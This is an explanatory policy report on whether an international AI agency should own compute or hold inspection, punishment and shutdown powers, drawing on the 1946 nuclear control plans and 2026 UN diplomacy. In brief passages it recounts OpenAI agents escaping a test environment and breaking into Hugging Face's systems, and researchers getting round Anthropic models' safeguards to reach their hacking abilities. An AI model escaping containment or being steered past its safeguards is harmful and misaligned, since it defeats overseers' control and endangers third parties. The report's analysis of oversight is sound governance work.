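# Should an International AI Agency Have Its Own Computing Power or Powers of Enforcement?

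## The question and where governments stand in late 2026

An international AI agency would be a permanent body that states set up together and make responsible for some part of the world's most powerful artificial intelligence. In December 2026, no such body had powers over AI companies or governments. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating one. The next day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected global control of AI. China was already founding its own organisation in Shanghai.

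Most of the public argument is about whether an international AI agency should exist at all. What the agency could do, though, would depend mostly on what it controlled itself and what it had to ask governments or companies for. This matters for both computing power and enforcement. An agency with its own computers could test AI models without asking a company for time on its machines. Powers of enforcement would let it act against a government or developer that broke the rules. It could have one without the other, and many international bodies operate with neither.

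### Compute, frontier models and weights

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. During training, the chips repeatedly pass huge amounts of text, images and other data through a model and adjust the numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve its output. The trained weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one in 2026.

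Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is three times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. With only 1,000 such chips, the same run would take 900 days. A developer that wants to finish a run of this size quickly therefore needs many chips, and usually gathers them in a few places.

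This is why people who want an international agency keep coming back to compute. AI also depends heavily on data, skilled people and ideas about how to train, but data and ideas are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and install. Two users cannot have the full use of one chip at the same time, and a handful of companies dominate the making of the most advanced ones. The data centres that house them use enormous amounts of electricity and are visible in satellite images. An agency could own a data centre, station an inspector there or count the hardware going in, none of which it could do with an algorithm.

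Model weights are harder to control than chips. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they leave a developer's control. The same is true of weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Controlling compute therefore helps most before and during training and much less after release, when a copied model still needs chips to run, but far fewer than it took to train. Another weakness is that a chip count shows how much computing someone can do but very little about what they are doing with it. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date.

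### Six powers, and four ways to have each

Proposals for an agency mostly involve three uses of compute. The first is evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Evaluators have to run the model many times, but that takes far fewer chips than training it did. The second is verification, which means checking that a state or company did what it declared. An agency might repeat a small piece of a declared training run and see whether it produces the same weights. Rival governments would have to trust the machines used for this, which is the reason for proposing a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that all the parties have examined and accept. The third is building frontier models, which takes vastly more compute than testing or checking them. In the boldest version, the exclusive project, one internationally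 governed developer builds frontier AI and everyone else is banned from doing so.

Enforcement also comes in three kinds. Inspection means examining machines and records at a data centre or company, in person or through instruments. Punishment penalises whoever broke the rules, for example with a fine or the loss of chip supplies. Switching off stops the computation itself. This can be done with an off-switch, which is a technical way to disable chips or a whole data centre from outside, or with an order that the operator obeys.

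An agency can have any of these six powers to very different degrees. It may own the power outright, or rent or borrow it. Somebody else may have the machine or the legal authority but need the agency's consent to use it. Or the agency may only advise.

| Power | Owns | Rents or borrows | Holds a key | Advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for testing | Runs tests in its own data centre | Pays for cloud time, or tests on the developer's machines | Must approve each test on a state's machines | Publishes test methods for others |
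| Compute for checking | Runs its own trusted cluster | Uses a cluster that a member state lends | Must help unlock a cluster that rival states share | Recommends how states should check one another |
| Compute for building | Trains frontier models in its own data centres | Leases capacity from companies or states | Must approve large training runs in a joint project | Proposes research priorities |
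| Inspecting | Sends its own inspectors, with a right of entry | Sends experts on loan from governments | Must approve inspections that states carry out | Writes checklists for national inspectors |
| Punishing | Fines or suspends under its own rules | Asks national courts or customs to apply its penalties | Makes the finding that triggers states' sanctions | Recommends penalties |
| Switching off | Sends the shutdown command itself | Relies on an operator to obey its order | Holds one of several keys | Recommends a shutdown |

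The columns are not in strict order from strong to weak. An agency that owns a few racks of servers for testing may matter much less than one that owns no servers but whose finding of a breach obliges large economies to stop selling chips to the offender.

Another question for every enforcement proposal is whether each use of the power needs a new political decision. The agency can use a standing power under its own rules, without a new decision by each state. Under case-by-case state action, enforcement happens only when particular states choose to act. Governments can agree to a long list of penalties and still leave all of them to case-by-case action.

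### Some hard cases

Whether a rented cloud account counts as the agency's own compute depends on who can cut it off, even if it may feel like the agency's own in day-to-day work. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The directive relied on export controls, which, as TechCentral observed, Washington stretched from physical goods to a cloud service. An agency that used those models through an ordinary account would have lost them along with every other customer, without being accused of anything or given a hearing.

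With a rented account, the agency therefore uses compute that somebody else controls. How much that matters depends on the job. For routine testing, the agency could tolerate an interruption or spread its work over several providers in several countries. Renting looks much worse for checking one state's declarations on machines under a rival state's law, because the state under suspicion will say that the provider could have tampered with the result. If the agency built a frontier model on rented machines, the provider's government could veto the whole project. A long lease and treaty immunity from seizure would bring renting closer to ownership, though the provider's staff would still have physical access to the hardware.

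A public blacklist is also hard to classify. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls but cannot fine anyone. Listed countries suffer because governments and banks then restrict dealings with them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that bodies of this sort worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, TechCentral reports. By that reasoning, an agency with a blacklist has a power of enforcement if states have already accepted rules that attach consequences to a listing. If each government decides afresh whether to react, the list is only advice, though it may greatly embarrass the countries on it.

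If only states hold the keys to an off-switch, the agency might maintain the hardware and still have no power over it. Suppose instead that the agency holds *m* of *n* keys, and any *k* keys are enough to shut a data centre down. The agency can order a shutdown alone only if *m* is at least *k*, and it can block a shutdown that all the others want only if *m* is greater than *n* − *k*. With one key out of five and three needed, it can do neither. If all five are needed, the agency and each of the states can block a shutdown, but none of them can order one alone. Requiring all the keys protects everyone against a malicious shutdown, but it makes the switch close to useless against an offending government that holds a key.

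### From the 2023 proposal to the advisory body

The best-known proposal for an agency with hard powers came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In spring 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and superintelligence meant AI well beyond human ability. The founders proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea.

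*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says that enthusiasm for a single institution did not last the year. It argues instead for a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them, for two reasons. Building scientific understanding, sharing benefits and managing military risks are different jobs, and some jobs need every country while others need only a few capable and willing ones. The paper concedes that when there are several bodies, a government that dislikes one can turn to another or found a rival.

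Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members. Its interim report of December 2023 left open how closely the world's AI institutions should be linked. *Governing AI for Humanity*, its final report of September 2024, considered an international AI agency but stopped short of recommending one. It proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the UN has since created. It added that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement.

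Two people who took part in that body now think it is time to start. In July, Chesterman and Hall (2026) wrote in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that the risks "are no longer speculative" and called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency they describe is modest, though. It would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and host the exchange of sensitive information. Nearly all of these functions belong in the "advises" column, and the agency would not license every model. Their bolder suggestion is that a coalition of committed states should begin without waiting for the United States or China.

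### The Call of 21 September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A series of accidents contributed to the increase. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

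Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three numbered points. The first is for companies and includes mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. The second is for governments, which should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. The third calls on UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution", which should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

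The wording is careful and commits the signatories to none of the six powers. "Explore creating" commits them only to considering the idea. Standards are only advice unless somebody makes them binding. "Enable verification" could mean that the institution sends its own inspectors and runs its own trusted cluster, or merely that it gives governments a method for checking one another. The right to convene states allows the institution to call a meeting, but any action taken there would be case-by-case action by states. Before the institution can call that meeting, somebody has to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. If the institution cannot test models itself, it will depend on a developer or a government to report the crossing.

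The 22 signatories are two Finnish leaders, Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, and one leader from each of 19 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. France, Britain, Japan and India are also missing from the published list, which remained open to other leaders.

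Singapore went further than the Call five days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification, two jobs that need different institutions. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the proposal and asking the General Assembly to open negotiations.

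### The Security Council, the companies and Washington

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI on 23 September. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions". He called for licensing of frontier AI, which would give the licensing body real power because it could refuse a licence.

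The executives asked for less. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warnings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, an incident notification system, and evaluation and verification systems that would let *states* assess frontier models and check commitments. In these accounts neither man asked for an agency with its own compute or the power to impose penalties, although Altman had endorsed a proposal much closer to that in 2023.

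The companies have proposed some coercive regulators at home. In June, Amodei argued for a US federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a "standards body" that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, with US government backing and funding from AI developers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before they could be sold in the US. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country, but TechCentral noted that he did not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Countries that use these models without building them would not be represented on its board.

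The American government has consistently opposed global control of AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Security Council the next day that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*), a position he had also taken in February.

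The United States objects to more than enforcement. When the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel early in 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Although the panel's job is to write reports, the American delegate called it and the accompanying dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. This suggests that limiting the agency to the "advises" column would not win over the present administration. Washington does accept sharing best practice and dealing directly with Beijing. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September, Arab News reported that the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on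 International Cooperation considers the outcome a narrow deal on AI incidents.

### China, its new organisation and the UN calendar

China is friendlier to international bodies and vaguer about their powers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. In the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. But dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he spent much of his speech on what he called a "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers, and on the need to keep AI from becoming a rich countries' game. The reported remarks do not commit China to admitting inspectors.

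China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony Guterres attended. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. The number of signatories has since risen to 38, and China was the first to ratify. The organisation held its first summit in Beijing in November. It is less clear whether the treaty is formally in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date, but it also attaches that date to the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

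WAICO is thus an intergovernmental organisation for AI, so claims that the world has none are out of date, but it differs from the agency at issue here. Its reported tasks are to exchange experience and technology, align national strategies and run joint research and training projects, and they include none of the six powers. At the November summit an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to compute for all countries, but that is development aid and has little to do with testing or checking. No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* warns against dismissing the organisation for that reason, because it can shape the way much of the world uses AI without having authority. WAICO also looks like the rival organisation raised as a concern in the Carnegie paper, although the camps overlap, since Kazakhstan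 is a founding member and its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call.

In the latest UN vote, procedural disputes and rivalry between countries overshadowed AI governance itself. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. Norway, which had launched the Call two months before, voted against it, and the European Union also objected. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Several of the strongest supporters of an international agency were among the 57, so the vote doesn't measure opposition to one.

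The General Assembly will discuss the matter again at an informal plenary on 15 December 2026. The plenary is meant to gather political support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, which follows the first in Geneva in July 2026. Neither the plenary nor the second Dialogue has a draft charter for an agency before it. Singapore's convention is the closest thing to a negotiating proposal, and it leaves open whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

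## Why an agency might need powers of its own: the argument since 1946

Singapore's proposal leaves open who would enforce a convention on AI. The United States faced the same question about atomic energy in early 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that other countries would build them too. Its advisers first considered an agency that would only inspect, but concluded that it would fail and proposed one that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous reactors. They made the first full case for giving an international body such powers, and people now repeat much of it in arguing about AI, including some parts that fit AI badly.

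### The case against inspection alone

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, appointed a committee in January 1946 to prepare for talks at the new United Nations. Its chairman, Dean Acheson, gave the technical work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. One of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, all five agreed on a plan. They presented it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

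The popular idea at the time was to outlaw atomic bombs, leave each country free to develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check. The consultants began with that idea and rejected it unanimously. Their technical objection was that producing fuel for power and producing bombs involve nearly the same steps for most of the way. An inspector who saw lawful equipment at a lawful plant would still have to work out what the operator meant to do with the product. Material could go missing at any stage, so inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant separating uranium by diffusion. Inspectors would also have to check people as well as meters, including the whereabouts of scientists, engineers and probably students.

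The consultants also doubted that inspectors would know enough. Inspectors cannot look for a method of evasion they have never heard of, and an operator who discovers one will hide it. The controlling agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as the people trying to evade its controls. An agency that only inspected would fall behind, because good physicists would not want to spend their careers auditing other people's plants.

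Above all, they thought inspection would do nothing to reduce national rivalry. Each government would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that fear would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Foreign inspectors would also regularly cause incidents by questioning citizens about their good faith.

Inspection has since done better than the consultants expected. The IAEA has inspected nationally owned reactors for decades, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the consultants' point about knowledge still holds. AI training methods can change within months, much faster than reactor designs do, and an inspector who has never trained a large model may not recognise a new way of hiding one.

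### An authority that owned the dangerous work

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on the activities they considered "intrinsically dangerous", which were mining uranium and thorium, running the plants that turn them into bomb material, and researching atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the rest, such as running small research reactors, under licence and with light inspection. They would lease their fuel from the Authority in a form that was hard to use in a bomb.

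If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else's mine has found a violation, and does not have to prove what the owner intends, as would be necessary if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light". Although the consultants did not expect inspectors to find every hidden site, they believed that a secret programme big enough to matter would need so many conspicuous steps between mine and bomb that no government could hide all of them.

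The Authority's engineers would also design and operate reactors themselves, which would give them the knowledge to help them recognize misuse. They could choose designs and sites that were easy to audit, and leave an ore deposit unmined if mining it would be hard to audit. The value of hands-on knowledge is also the oldest argument for giving an AI agency its own computers, since people who run the technology are more likely to notice when somebody else is misusing it.

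*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that a host government could still send soldiers into the Authority's plants and that the Authority could not stop them. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal". The report estimated that the offender would then need a year or more to have enough bombs to influence a war, and the other countries could use that time to prepare.

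One of the drafters imagined a country called Ruritania whose ruler throws out the Authority's staff. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, retells what was supposed to happen next. When the other members get no satisfactory answer, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. The Authority would have owned a great deal of property, but it would not have punished anyone itself. Interference with its property would have warned the member states, which would then have decided case by case how to respond.

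### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and wanted to add sanctions. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed this, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time, according to Wu. Lilienthal granted that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch appealed to Truman, who sided with him.

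In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences. They were possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters. He wanted punishment to be fast because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up that time.

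The proposal still did not say who would punish offenders. A later American memorandum left the response to the Security Council. It also suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" broadly enough to include preparations for one, which would let states invoke their right of self-defence. The Authority would have had no troops either way. Baruch's change would have stopped an offender from vetoing its own punishment, but other governments would still have had to volunteer to carry it out.

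### The Soviet reply and the end of the plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later by proposing a ban on atomic weapons in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). According to a newspaper report of the time, *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, countries would stop making atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Committees would work on control and sanctions. The Security Council would deal with violations, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

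Gromyko objected to every part of the American plan that gave the Authority power of its own. He said that the plan's supporters greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he considered incompatible with national sovereignty. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", saying that the Authority would interfere in countries' internal affairs and eventually act arbitrarily.

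The two governments also disagreed about the order of the steps. The American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working, but set no exact date for that. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be well placed if the plan collapsed. Moscow could see that advantage as a reason to refuse. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before it knew whether anyone would verify the rest of the agreement. Any agreement to hand over chips or model weights would raise the same problem, because the country in the lead has the most to lose by going first.

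Positions moved a little during the talks. On 7 November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed special inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Commission still adopted a report based on the American plan at the end of December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to *international control*, a history on the website of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote, and Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to use this offer to move the argument away from the veto. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in 1948. The General Assembly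 suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

Delegates were already calling the clause on the veto "unrealistic" in private, as Time's *international faces to the sun* reported in 1946, but a plan without penalties would probably have failed as well. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Nobody tried an agency with these powers, so the episode is little evidence of whether one would work. It is much better evidence of how hard it is to get a country that expects to catch up to accept such powers.

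American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. Two of the government's leading scientists correctly estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought 20 years more likely. A government that expects such a long lead has little reason to trade it away while it is still worth something.

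Researchers on AI governance mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work. In their 2021 history of the plan, which the review covers, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe are less gloomy than most. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology looks dangerous enough, although the support may be thin and cynical. They also think such proposals expand what governments can imagine. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the idea of international ownership for AI.

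### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and they come from a handful of manufacturers. But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a monopoly would have disrupted little, whereas the chips that train a frontier model also do a great deal of harmless computing. An agency could therefore treat a data centre outside its control as a "red light" only above some size, and that limit would go out of date like any other compute threshold.

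This is partly a difference of degree. The consultants knew that the line between safe and dangerous work would shift, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. They were also too confident about the raw material, since prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

Ownership is a bigger difference. In 1948 Oppenheimer described atomic energy as a field "untouched by pre-existing national patterns of control". The American plants belonged to one government, which was offering to hand them over. Frontier AI belongs largely to private companies with shareholders and hundreds of millions of users, so an agency would first have to buy them out, expropriate them or persuade governments to do so.

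The comparison is weakest on seizure. A government that seized a reactor in 1946 would still have had a year of work ahead of it. One that seizes a data centre holding a finished model can use the model at once, so other countries would have no warning before the danger began. It can also copy the model quickly. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, can be copied over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes. Spreading the agency's data centres over several countries would keep a balance between those countries, as in the 1946 plan, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from. The 1946 reasoning applies better to a centre that holds no powerful finished model, because whoever seizes it still has to train one.

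### The argument as a condition

The reasoning of 1946 can be written as one inequality. Suppose that a state has signed an agreement limiting AI and is thinking of breaking it. Let *g* be its gain from cheating, *d* the chance of detection, *a* the chance that anyone acts after detection, and *L* the loss that the action imposes, including any of the gain that the punishers take back. The state expects cheating to cost it *d* × *a* × *L*, so the threat deters it when

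*d* × *a* × *L* > *g*.

The table works this through with *g* = 10 and *L* = 40. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance that anyone acts (*a*) | *d* × *a* × *L* | Result when *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 | Cheating pays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 | Cheating does not pay |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10.8 | Cheating just fails to pay |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 8 | Cheating pays |

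Starting from the first row, raising *a* by 0.3 increases the product more than raising *d* by 0.4, because *a* is the smaller factor. The last row shows a problem for any agency that has only inspectors. With these numbers, even perfect detection deters no one if the chance of action is below one in four.

The proposal from Lilienthal's group would have changed three of the four terms. Ownership would raise *d*, because a mine is easier to detect than a government's intentions, and *a*, because governments that want to avoid a quarrel have fewer excuses when a violation is obvious. It would also lower *g*, because a state that trusts the system has less to gain from a secret programme of its own. Baruch wanted to raise *a* further and to raise *L* as well. The veto would have pushed *a* towards zero in the Security Council whenever the offender was one of the five permanent members, although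 other states could still have acted outside the Council.

A standing power affects the same terms. An agency that can send inspectors without asking permission raises *d*. One that can impose a penalty under its own rules raises *a*, provided that states then carry the penalty out. Deterrence depends on how likely the cheater thinks punishment is, so a penalty has no deterrent effect if nobody expects the agency to use it.

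The condition does little to prevent accidents. OpenAI did not decide that its agents should break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no decision for a threatened penalty to deter, though the threat might have made the company more careful beforehand. Once a system is out of control, somebody has to be able to stop it, and punishment comes too late to do that.

### When the cheater becomes too strong to punish

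The inequality assumes that the others can still hurt the cheater after it has cheated. That was already doubtful with nuclear weapons, and some people expect advanced AI to bring a larger advantage. Suppose the gain is 100 instead of 10 and the loss is still 40. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the cheater would lose 40 and come out 60 ahead. In practice the expected loss would shrink as the gain grew, because few governments would dare to punish a state whose AI could cripple their networks or weapons, and those that tried might do little damage.

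The others must then detect the violation, decide what to do and do it before the cheater becomes too strong. In 1946 the consultants thought they would have a year or more after a seizure, and Baruch feared they would have less. If inspectors discover a forbidden 90-day AI training run on day 30, the rest of the world has 60 days left to decide and act, and a council that spends two months on procedure leaves no time to act. On this view, a standing power is valuable mainly because it saves time.

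How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI confers an advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* recounts an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Because spies got atomic secrets out of Los Alamos, Ord argued that key ideas in AI would leak even under security that tight, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He worried that the leader would then have little time for safety work. But if he is right, a cheater would also have trouble getting too far ahead for others to catch up, and punishment after the fact would still be somewhat effective.

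### A state acts alone: the directive of June 2026

The case for an agency with standing powers rests partly on the belief that *a* is low when states have to choose. The US directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days shows that it can be high. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shut off both that day. An AP report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

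An American company reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could access their hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department based its controls on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had not previously claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. Two weeks later it exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos, along with Anthropic's foreign staff.

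No existing or proposed international agency could have moved that fast. But the government was acting against a company under its own law, which risks far less than acting against another great power. The case is therefore no evidence that the United States would punish China as quickly, or that anyone would punish the United States. It does show how widely one state's action can reach, since customers all over the world lost access to the models through a decision their governments had no part in.

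The directive was a weak deterrent because Anthropic had no published rule to break, and a developer cannot avoid a penalty without knowing what triggers it. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the reported bypass narrow and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

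The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting national security first, saying that some things are "simply more important than revenue cycles". Her department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. These accounts don't prove that the dispute led to the directive, but outsiders could not rule it out because nobody independent had examined the evidence. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but wanted such decisions protected from "impulse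 and political favoritism".

### Mutual threats of sabotage

States might also hold one another back without any agency or treaty, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would act if a rival were building AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then covertly sabotage training runs, and if that failed it could attack power supplies or data centres. Each side knows this, so each has a reason not to try to build such AI. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

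The proposal tries to address the problem of a cheater becoming too strong by having the attack come before the project succeeds. It also relies on self-interest, so *a* could be high, because a state that fears domination would have reason to act even without a treaty.

But sabotage mainly takes away the gain, so it must be very reliable to deter a project with a huge gain. Suppose the project costs 10 and would bring 100 if it succeeded, and *s* is the chance that an attack stops it. Leaving aside any other damage from the attack, the project is still worth starting unless *d* × *a* × *s* is above 0.9. With *d* = 0.9, *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, again only as an illustration, the product is 0.43, so the project is worth starting. Repeated attempts would improve the saboteur's odds, and missiles would do damage far beyond the cost of the project. But a state that expects missiles has good reason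 to hide its data centres or put them underground, which lowers both *d* and *s*.

Critics have concentrated on detection. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that governments would find it much harder to track a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can see a missile launch, but AI progress comes in many steps, and some are software improvements that leave no trace outside the building. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous development, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines. A late line leaves too little time to act, but an early one means threatening war over a project that may be harmless.

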